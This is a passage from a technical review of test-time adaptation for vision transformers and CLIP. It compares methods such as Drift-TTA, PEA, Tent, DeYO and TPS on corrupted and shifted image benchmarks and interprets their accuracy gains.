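In all the models they tested, these summaries separated clean from corrupted images more clearly as severity increased. Each summary combines all the blocks into one number, so it can't be used to identify the block where clean and corrupted features start to differ. Sabour and colleagues also measured the drift between clean and corrupted features at successive depths in an unadapted transformer. As in an unadapted ResNet, drift measured at a late depth may have begun much earlier.

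Across the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-100-C, average drift correlated with error ($r = 0.73$). Severity raises both, which explains at least part of the correlation. Like most results on layer-wise distances in ResNets, this correlation concerns error before adaptation, not the gain from adaptation.

The paper's method, Drift-TTA, keeps the transformer's weights fixed and adds small trainable modules to every block. It trains the modules to make each block's features for a corrupted image resemble those for a cleaner version of the same image. For each corruption, Sabour and colleagues trained the modules on the other 14, then adjusted each module's strength on the target images to lower the entropy of the predictions. On CIFAR-100-C at the highest severity, this raised the accuracy of ViT-B/16, a transformer of the same size as ViT-Base, from 61.6% to 78.2%. A version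 trained without clean images reached 74.9%. The modules tested on Gaussian noise had been trained on two similar kinds of noise, so these tests are easier than they may appear.

Drift-TTA can learn new combinations of features, so its success doesn't show that means and variances were the problem. PEA, one of the methods in the comparison, is closer to recomputing statistics. It uses feature statistics from clean images to align a transformer's intermediate layers one after another, without gradient steps. PEA reached 75.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100-C and raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 55.5% to 64.5%.

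PEA's gain of 9.0 points on ImageNet-C is two and a half times NEO's, from nearly the same starting accuracy. The two studies used different numbers of images, but the larger gain suggests that correcting intermediate layers also helps in transformers. PEA's gains ranged from about 1.3 points on noise to 31 on contrast. In the ResNet-50 of Schneider and colleagues, accuracy improved more on noise than on any other family of corruptions, so the corruptions that are easiest to repair differ between networks.

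PEA and Drift-TTA both change layers throughout the transformer, so neither isolates the effect of adapting the early layers. Lee and colleagues provide the more direct evidence, because they improved a transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-C by adapting only its first block.

### Which shifts benefit in CLIP

CLIP learns from pairs of images and captions. It classifies an image by comparing its embedding with text embeddings of the class names, so it needs no training on the particular classes. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared more than 20 adaptation methods on CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder.

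Without adaptation, this model averaged 57.2% accuracy on four natural shifts (ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch). It reached 63.8% on a group of specialized datasets covering subjects such as car models and flowers, and 25.5% on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. The table shows the gains of six methods in percentage points.

| Method | What it changes | Natural shifts | Specialized datasets | Corruptions |
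|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | Normalization layers | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| SAR | Normalization layers | 0.3 | 0.2 | 6.1 |
| DeYO | Normalization layers | 0.7 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| BATCLIP | Normalization layers for images and text | 0.3 | 0.3 | 5.4 |
| TPS | Text embeddings of the classes | 5.8 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| OnZeta | Predictions, using earlier test images | 2.7 | 5.6 | 3.9 |

The methods that adapt normalization layers mainly help with corruptions. CLIP made more errors on corruptions before adaptation, but that does not explain the whole difference, because DeYO removed about 13% of the errors on corruptions and less than 2% of those on natural shifts.

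Huang and colleagues attribute the pattern to low-level statistics, which corruptions disturb and normalization layers can recalibrate, and they cite Burns and Steinhardt in support. The accuracy figures are consistent with this explanation but don't test it directly, and they don't show whether the useful changes were in early or late normalization layers.

These methods train the scale and offset that follow normalization rather than recomputing statistics, because CLIP's transformer already computes new statistics for every patch. Their results depend heavily on the training signal. Tent lowers the entropy of all predictions, while SAR leaves out unreliable images and DeYO also checks how predictions depend on local patches. All three change normalization layers, but DeYO gained almost seven times as much as Tent on corruptions.

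The average for natural shifts hides differences between the datasets. BATCLIP gained 2.0 points on ImageNet-R but lost 1.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, and its accuracy on ImageNet-V2 hardly changed. The same method can therefore lower accuracy on sketches while raising it on other renditions, although the cause is uncertain because BATCLIP changes the text encoder.

TPS did much better on renditions, gaining 5.3 points on ImageNet-R and 4.2 on ImageNet-Sketch. But it also gained 3.6 points on the ordinary ImageNet validation images, which have no comparable shift to repair. TPS makes many altered copies of each test image and learns from the most confident predictions, which can improve accuracy on any photograph. Most of its gain on renditions is therefore probably a general improvement in accuracy.

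Large-scale pretraining does not always remove the need for adaptation. Like the pretrained ResNeXt networks discussed earlier, CLIP was trained on a very large collection of internet images, yet its accuracy fell from 66.7% on ImageNet to 25.5% on ImageNet-C, and adapting its normalization layers recovered up to 9.5 points. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the ResNeXt networks were also trained on ImageNet and their scores are averages over all five corruption severities.
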